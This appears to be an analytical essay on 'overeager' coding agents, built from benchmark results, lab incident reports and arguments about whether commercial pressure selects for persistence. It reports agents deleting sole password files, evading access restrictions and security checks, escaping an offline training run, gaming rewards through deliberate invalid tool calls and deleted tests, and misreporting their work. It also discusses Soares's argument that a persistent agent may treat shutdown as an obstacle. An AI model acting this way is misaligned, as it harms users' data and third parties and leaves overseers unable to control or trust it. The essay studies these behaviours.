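*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which an agent could do harm while carrying out a harmless request. In one, the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. The researchers tried four agent products, and three deleted the passwords.

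The researchers also compared two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the user allowed. In these paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included that statement, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the statement was missing (13 of 76, inferred from the published significance test). Since the agent stayed within the limits it was given, many of these failures seem to be wrong guesses about permission rather than a determination to finish at any cost.

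How often agents overstepped also depended heavily on the harness. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent whose harness asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the harnesses. Customers with long jobs complain about the same kind of pause that prevents damage in these tests.

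In a second benchmark, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, adjusted the choice of scenarios to each agent as the results came in.

| | Fixed benchmark | Adaptive benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | about 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Choice of scenarios | set in advance | steered towards those that had caused overstepping |
| What counts as overstepping | breaking a limit defined for the scenario | the same, plus adding or deleting files without being asked |
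| Range across agents and models | 0.2–27.7% | 4.8–57.2% |

In the adaptive benchmark, agents overstepped in 19.5% of runs. The method deliberately ran the scenarios that caused trouble more often and added wording to increase the pressure, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to the combination of the two.

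The combination of agent framework and model matters more than it appeared to in the fixed benchmark. OpenHands had the lowest rates of overstepping in that benchmark, but OpenHands paired with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate in the adaptive one. The adaptive benchmark's broader definition may account for some of this, since it counts leaving an extra file behind as overstepping.

Newer Claude models failed less often on Anthropic's own test of destructive actions in live systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. METR's time horizons rose over the same three models, so an agent that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more destructive.

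Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports significantly less reckless behaviour than before, but the model ignored explicit constraints about as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In monitored internal use, Opus 5 tried to get around safety checks or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion is one model response and these attempts are evenly spread, up to 5% of 500-response runs could include such an attempt.

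Internal users of Opus 5 also complained that it kept checking answers it had already verified, much like the agents with a long termination lag. External testers complained that it did less than they asked and left instructions unfinished.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI, earlier models that met a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying.

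In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after an hour's work, got past a restriction on outside access and published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

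The model tried to publish because its instructions conflicted, and it succeeded because it kept working on a part of the task where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's comparison is the best evidence that persistence can turn a misjudgment into an incident, though it doesn't include a count of attempts by either model.

In the second case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem, and the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked it, the model evaded the check and stated its intent to do so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

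OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to act less often without permission. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out. OpenAI continued monitoring after it restored access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

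The replay was a favourable test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. OpenAI also gave no figures, so readers cannot compare the old and new rates. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less.

### Explanations other than persistence

OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. An agent that has lost a restriction from its context may break it without being any more persistent, so long runs could contain more violations even if persistence did not cause them.

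Mistaken beliefs do not explain every case. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The company's analysis of the model's internal computations indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while taking them. An incident with Opus 5 falls between a mistake and a knowing violation. The model opened a web page of a kind its instructions told it to report as inaccessible. In its reasoning, it first acknowledged that the rule was unambiguous, then argued that the rule did not apply, and it did not tell the user.

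A test can give an agent access that the test's designers meant to withhold, or block something they meant to allow. In one of Anthropic's cases, a security check wrongly rejected a code change, and an intermediate version of Opus 5 worked around it. In another, an early version tried to get back into a service after being accidentally logged out. Faults created the obstacles in both cases, but there would have been no incident if the agent had stopped and asked.

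A model that had learned to value a correct submission above the work of producing one would have found the private solutions in OpenAI's second case useful. METR recorded similar cheating in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of cheating overlaps with overeagerness. *Reward Hacking*, from the same notes on the Mythos Preview card, lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them as overeager behaviour, although deleting a test can also improve a score. The same notes mention agents that retried failed actions hundreds of times, which is persistence but not overstepping.

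### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was to run in ChatGPT and Codex and complete complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also cited how it described its work to users.

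Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an account of Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, says that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it does what people want. The model went ahead with work without asking permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done.

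The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said the difficulty was keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy when it meets an obstacle. Nearly three years after users complained that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy, OpenAI was using the same word for one side of a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the trade-off as a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorized actions.

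Comparing two models cannot establish that reducing laziness caused the overstepping, because OpenAI may have changed many other things between them. A model can also give a false account of its work without being persistent. The case does show that overstepping can keep a model from being released, even when the model is better at finishing tasks. It does not show how often the model overstepped, because OpenAI published neither the test scores nor the standard that the model missed.

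OpenAI had another incident that month with a different model. According to Mint, an agent in a training run that was meant to be offline reached a public chatbot on 20 September. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

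OpenAI said it would focus on the safety of future models. It gave no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra when it confirmed the decision to abandon the model before launch, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

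## Whether commercial pressure selects for tenacity

Companies that sell coding agents have a reason to make them persistent, because customers pay for finished work. If customers choose agents that finish, and developers keep the training changes that produce them, persistent models will become more common with each generation. But OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can reject a model for going too far. Whether the pressure for tenacity outweighs the pressure against it depends on what buyers pay for and what developers carry over from one model to the next.

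### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue most directly that commercial pressure selects for tenacity, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they write that companies are unlikely to build lazy AIs because the industry is competitive and users will not want an AI that is lazy about their requests. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they say that some AIs have already acted a bit lazy and that the labs "retrained them to push harder". They expect this to continue because harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, require more initiative, and because a tendency to do useful work is difficult to separate from a tendency to persevere.

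Only part of that history is on record. OpenAI said its January 2024 update to GPT-4 Turbo would reduce laziness, but it did not describe any retraining. When GPT-5.1 stopped early on long tasks, OpenAI's published fix was a prompt. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also cite METR's growing time horizons, on the grounds that longer tasks need more initiative. But the time horizon measures task difficulty, so it is at best indirect evidence about initiative.

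Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can get persistence without aiming for it. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they describe a computer security exercise in which the server that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and o1 found a way to launch it and get the hidden text. They stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The incident is evidence that such behaviour can arise without specific training, but a single case is weak evidence of how often it does.

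More generally, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and between countries to select AI agents in roughly the way that nature selects organisms. He lists traits that could spread, including being useful, appearing useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. He does not list tenacity, but an agent that finishes its work is useful, and one that works through the night may appear useful. Buyers who cannot easily check an agent's work may be as willing to buy one that confidently reports success as one that succeeds.

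Soares argued in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to behave as if one wants something are two aspects of the same thing. He did not discuss markets, but if he is right, customers who pay for long tasks will get persistent agents whether or not they care about persistence.

### What would count as evidence

Hendrycks argues that AI products can meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. His reasoning is that a supplier keeps improving a product that sells, and its competitors imitate it.

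To show that this reasoning does not depend on genes, Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in any population. In its usual form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, such as the share of long tasks on which a model works to the end, and z̄ is its average across the models in use. The growth in a model's use is *w*, its average is w̄, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a model and its successor. The first term is positive if persistent models gain users faster. The second term depends on whether developers keep the trait in the next version.

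Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models have equal use. One works to the end on 60% of long tasks and the other on 80%, for an average of 70%. Over a year, use of the first stays the same and use of the second grows by half. If each company's next model is as persistent as its last, the average, weighted by use, rises to 72%. But if the second company cuts its new model's rate to 75% to save on computing, the average falls to 69%, even though buyers favoured the more persistent model.

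Even when persistent models gain users faster, persistence may not be the reason. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with a toy that sorts balls by size through a series of holes. If the smallest balls are all green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy has selected for small size, not colour. A model that sells because it writes better code may also be more persistent, and its sales would not show whether customers value persistence.

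There is good evidence that models vary in tenacity. In an experiment by Chen, Zhao and colleagues on tasks that an agent could not finish alone, Kimi K2.5 often ran until the harness cut it off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The evidence that tenacity is retained from one model to the next is mixed. Within about seven months of 2025, OpenAI's models went from needing prompts to keep going, to searching too much, and back to stopping early.

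The evidence is weakest for a link between persistence and sales. Some Claude Code subscribers cancelled in April 2026 over the lower effort setting, and one aider user planned to cancel two subscriptions because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so thorough. But Cursor users went back to an older model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too much. These are anecdotes, and the models differed in more than persistence. A developer could get better evidence by randomly giving customers one of two versions that differ mainly in how readily they stop, then comparing renewals and spending. OpenAI said in 2023 that it ran A/B tests on live users before releasing models, so companies can run such an experiment, but they would probably keep it private.

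*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* examines a related question, whether persistence predicts performance. The researchers proposed that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie an agent's ability to complete long tasks, and they built small tests of these traits. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The researchers call these results preliminary. The strongest result concerns adaptability rather than persistence, and almost any two tests will correlate across a set of models if some of the models are better overall.

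### A company that trains on its customers' reactions

Cursor, the code editor company, comes closest to training directly on customer feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor gives users a version of the model, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in one day.

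All of Lewontin's conditions hold here. The versions differ, users respond to them, and each new version starts from the last. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the trained model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report sales or measure persistence, but the shorter wait is evidence against the idea that training on customers' reactions always produces agents that work longer.

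The loop also favoured stopping early for a while. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but this reward did not discourage excessive questions. Editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

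A simpler flaw had a similar effect. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Training on customers' reactions had thus taught the model to avoid difficult work in two ways, and Cursor intervened both times.

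Jackson and colleagues say most interactions are still short, so users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. They expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Users would then react less frequently, but to a complete result instead of a single edit. That would more directly reward finishing a task, but it would give Cursor fewer chances to learn which part of a long run went wrong.

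### Breeding or natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to predict what will evolve. They accept that market competition meets those conditions, but they point out that people choose which AI systems to develop and release, as breeders choose which dogs to mate. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly varied copies of itself. Developers also copy ideas from one another and make large, planned changes, whereas natural selection mostly works through small variations passed from parent to offspring.

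Breeders have made many dog breeds meek and obedient, but they have also bred aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the outcome of such selection depends on what the breeder wants. They warn that a "domesticated" AI need not be safe, since an army could breed one to kill. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment.

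Cursor's corrections to Composer resemble selective breeding, as does the spread of loops from Huntley's script to Anthropic's plugin. In the second case, developers copied a program that runs the model repeatedly, so persistence could spread without a more persistent model. A forecast based on the breeding analogy would look at what developers measure and reward, and would account for the possibility that they change direction quickly when they see something they dislike.

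Hendrycks argues that competition can push developers towards systems they would not have chosen. He points to the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

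The aviation comparison fits agents only in part. A customer whose agent deletes the only copy of a password file has a strong reason to switch to another product, as a frightened passenger does. But when OpenAI's long-running model, against instructions, published its result in a public contest, some of the consequences fell on the other participants. Customers have less reason to avoid a persistent agent if its mistakes harm other people instead of them.

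### Finished work or long hours

Buyers may want completed work and tolerate long runs only because they have to. If two agents deliver the same result, one in an hour and the other in ten, a programmer who is waiting will usually choose the faster one. If buyers do see long runs this way, commercial selection favours persistence only when stopping sooner would leave the job unfinished.

Some products do compete this way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares coding agents by time and cost per task. Cursor's command-line agent took 6.7 minutes on average with Composer 2.5, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes at medium reasoning effort and 17.7 at maximum. Composer in its fast mode cost $0.44 a task, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost $4.14. But agents on high reasoning settings scored best,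 so a customer could reasonably pay for either quality or speed.

Cursor has partly pitched itself on short waits, which let a developer stay with the problem and follow the agent's progress. In a 2025 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer, a speaker named Robinson said that a wait of about 20 minutes, for example, is long enough for a developer to turn to something else. But Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the company also promoted Composer 2.5 for sustained work on long-running tasks, and in the same release named effort calibration (how well the model matches its effort to the task) as a priority. A model that did well on both counts would persist on some jobs and stop promptly on others.

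Some customers do run agents for as long as companies advertise, and those runs became expensive enough for GitHub to change its prices. The advertised hours could still be mostly publicity, because a figure such as 30 hours is easy to remember and compare. If companies compete over that figure, they can raise it without changing the model, and commercial pressure would then affect only the announcements.

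### Who pays for another step

The code-hosting company GitHub sells a coding assistant called Copilot, whose plans used to include a monthly number of requests. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost a customer the same amount. It had absorbed much of the rising cost, and it called this arrangement "no longer sustainable". From 1 June 2026 it charged by the number of tokens used, at each model's listed rates.

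Plan prices stayed the same, but what the plans covered changed. The Pro plan costs $10 a month and includes $10 of credits. At the 32 cents a step from the earlier example of a 30-hour run, those credits would pay for about 31 steps, or half an hour at one step a minute. Discounts for repeated text would make the credits last longer. Business customers can pool their credits, and their administrators can cap spending or allow extra use at the published rates.

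Billing by the token and billing by subscription give the two sides of the sale opposite interests.

| How the customer pays | Who pays for another hour of work | Customer's interest | Seller's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, or a fixed price per request | The seller, up to the plan's limits | Continue if further work might help at all | Stop once the customer is satisfied |
| By the token, directly or through credits | The customer | Stop when further work is not worth its price | Continue if tokens are profitable |

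Under a flat price, customers want a persistent agent but the seller has a reason to restrain it, which is why users suspected OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 of saving money at their expense. Under per-token billing, a seller with spare capacity earns more from an agent that rechecks its work, but may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Neither arrangement clearly selects for tenacity. GitHub's position is more complicated because Copilot offers models from several companies, and a model developer that charges by the token could earn more from the same long session that was costing GitHub money.

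GitHub's account shows that customers used long sessions heavily when an extra hour cost them nothing, which is weak evidence of what they would pay. Since the change in June, the same customers have been charged for each step. If those who ran agents for hours continue to do so on credits, they value the work at more than its cost, but if they switch to short requests, much of the earlier demand depended on the flat price. GitHub could check which has happened with data it already has.

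### Pressure to stop

Delay, cost and overstepping give companies reasons to make an agent stop. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort after some users complained of long waits, though it later reversed the change. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model was better at finishing tasks.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers penalizing an AI for doing too much while solving a problem, or for persisting when a problem would take too much effort. They guess that real companies would not do this because it would interfere with the profits from "hard-going tenacious agents" such as o1.

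The record so far goes partly against this guess. OpenAI trained its long-running model to act without permission less often, Anthropic says it trains Claude to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous, and Cursor made effort calibration a priority. But the guess is more specifically about penalizing persistence on problems that would take too much effort, and none of these companies has said it does that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such training to be a "surface patch" that would not hold in a superintelligent system. Evidence from current products does not settle that claim.

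### Does a persistent agent want something?

The selection argument matters more if tenacity brings other traits with it. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings or inner states. We wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

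Soares argues that long tasks in a complicated world always run into surprises. An agent that drifts to a new target after every setback will not finish, so an agent that does finish must keep returning to the same one. He also argues that this target may not be the one the developers trained for, just as humans, whom evolution shaped to reproduce, invented birth control. He adds that an agent that is good at removing obstacles may treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle.

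He calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and given his definition it is. His further claims, the ones that imply danger, do not follow from that definition. He says he gives even less argument for the claim about unintended targets. Boudry doubts the general approach, writing in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that arguments which derive a drive for self-preservation from intelligence rest on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

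One reply to Soares is that the goal can be outside the model. A harness can give a language model the user's goal, report each setback and carry out whatever the model suggests next. The whole system keeps returning to the goal, so it meets Soares's definition. But the goal is a line of text that the user can edit or delete, and the model does not have to preserve it. Loops such as Huntley's work in much this way.

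Another reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to continue after a failed test without the model representing a finished program and working towards it. Yang, Xue and colleagues easily retrained a model to stop sooner, which is consistent with persistence being a learned habit, although retraining could also change a goal.

A review of Soares's post on the forum LessWrong accepts his main point but denies that it implies catastrophe. The reviewer observes that safety researchers may be reassured that language models do not pursue long-term goals, while investors see this as a problem to solve, so progress on it is bad news for the researchers. But the reviewer suggests that an AI might also care more about acting with integrity than about finishing a task, as people do. Developers might be able to design its goals so that resisting the developers never looks attractive, or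 they could avoid building such systems and keep people involved in each decision.

The evidence from recent models is mixed. OpenAI's long-running model kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had returned to the user, as Soares would predict. But successive Claude models completed longer tasks while failing Anthropic's test of destructive actions less often. Training can evidently make an agent better at long tasks while reducing at least some of the behaviour that Soares expects to accompany that ability.

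### Satisficers that become maximizers

Persistence would be less worrying in an agent that stopped as soon as its work was good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for decisions of this kind. He argued that people rarely have the information or time to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. The level tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A /goal condition with a target Lighthouse score of 90 and a limit of five tries is a satisficing rule, except that the user sets the level.

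Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer might not stay one if it could rewrite itself. His satisficer is content once its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, reaches a threshold. If *U* measures what the agent values, then in general

E(*U*, if an agent maximizes *U*) ≥ E(*U*, if an agent satisfices *U*)

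A satisficer would generally get a higher expected value by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. The exception is a world in which others punish maximizers. A satisficer with a complicated plan might therefore find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer that carries out the plan. Armstrong concluded that satisficers could be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers had ruled out this route. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about lazy AIs, which might build a harder-working AI to do the job for them.

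Armstrong added a commenter's example to his post. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she becomes a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, so she can expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, which meets her threshold.

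However, Sally could get the same result just by deciding in advance to refuse the nine. Other commenters objected to Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. An agent that needs an expected nine paperclips would accept a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the average is ten, although it would almost certainly end up with none. A more natural satisficer would count only the first nine and reject the gamble. Armstrong answered that this second agent is already a maximizer, with a limit on how much it can value. As he noted in the post, such an agent may keep obsessively counting its paperclips, because each count makes it slightly more certain it has enough.

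If a definition of satisficing doesn't specify how an agent chooses between acceptable options, the agent might choose the safest acceptable plan or one that takes over a factory. Later researchers have tried to specify this choice. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so exceeding the target counts as a miss, as does falling short.

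Armstrong's argument concerns an agent that can calculate expected values and rewrite itself. Current coding agents normally cannot change their own weights during a task, and the closest many of them can come is starting helper agents or writing a script that runs a model in a loop. His remark about obsessive counting applies to them more directly, because a coding task often has the same form as the capped goal, in that the tests either pass or fail and no result counts for more than a pass.

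### What continuing costs

A small model with invented numbers shows how such a goal can produce endless work. Suppose an agent has written a patch that has a 0.9 probability of being correct, and it values a correct patch at 1 and an incorrect one at 0. Each check finds and fixes errors, cutting the remaining risk of error by 30%. The agent checks again as long as the gain outweighs the resources it uses.

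Before any checks, the risk of error is 0.1. The first check removes 0.03 of it and leaves 0.07. The second removes 30% of that, or 0.021. In general, check number *n* adds

0.03 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

to the chance that the patch is correct. If a check costs 0.01, the fourth is just worth making, since it adds 0.0103, and the fifth is not, since it adds 0.0072.

| Cost of each check | Checks the agent makes | Final chance that the patch is correct |
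|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 97.6% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.7% |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 99.97% |
| 0 | never stops | approaches 100% |

The same agent follows the same rule in every row. With a cost of 0.01 per check, it looks like a satisficer that stops when its work is good enough. With a cost of zero, it looks like an extreme maximizer, although its goal is only a single correct patch, because no finite number of checks makes it certain. Each tenfold reduction in the cost adds only about six checks, so even a very small cost makes it stop.

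An agent that loses nothing by checking would still continue forever even if each check also broke 0.5% of correct patches. The chance of a correct patch could then never rise above about 98.4%, but every check would still bring it slightly closer to that limit.

For an agent in training, this kind of cost exists only if the developer penalizes each step. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill described a similar effect on code, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026): "Work costs nothing to an LLM." He argued that people's limited time forces them to find simple designs, whereas a language model will keep adding code and make a system larger without making it better.

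A customer's bill affects how long an agent runs only if the developer trains the agent to economize, the user sets a spending cap, or someone decides that the agent has worked long enough. GitHub's credits charge the customer for the agent's steps, but the charge does not by itself give the model a reason to stop. The agent will therefore continue until one of these limits takes effect, even if the customer would rather it stopped sooner.

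In the model, changing the cost of checking could distinguish the cost-sensitive agent from a satisficer that checks its patch until it is at least 97% likely to be correct. At a cost of 0.01, both make four checks. At 0.001, the cost-sensitive agent makes ten and the satisficer still makes four. An agent that runs the tests a fixed number of times out of habit would not respond to a change in either the cost or the required certainty.

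Researchers could run this test on real agents by varying what they tell them about the cost of each step and how reliable the result has to be. Yang and colleagues ran a partial version. They told the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed, which should have lowered the standard it had to meet, but this saved little. That result fits a habit better than either kind of calculation, but they changed only one instruction and did not set a price.
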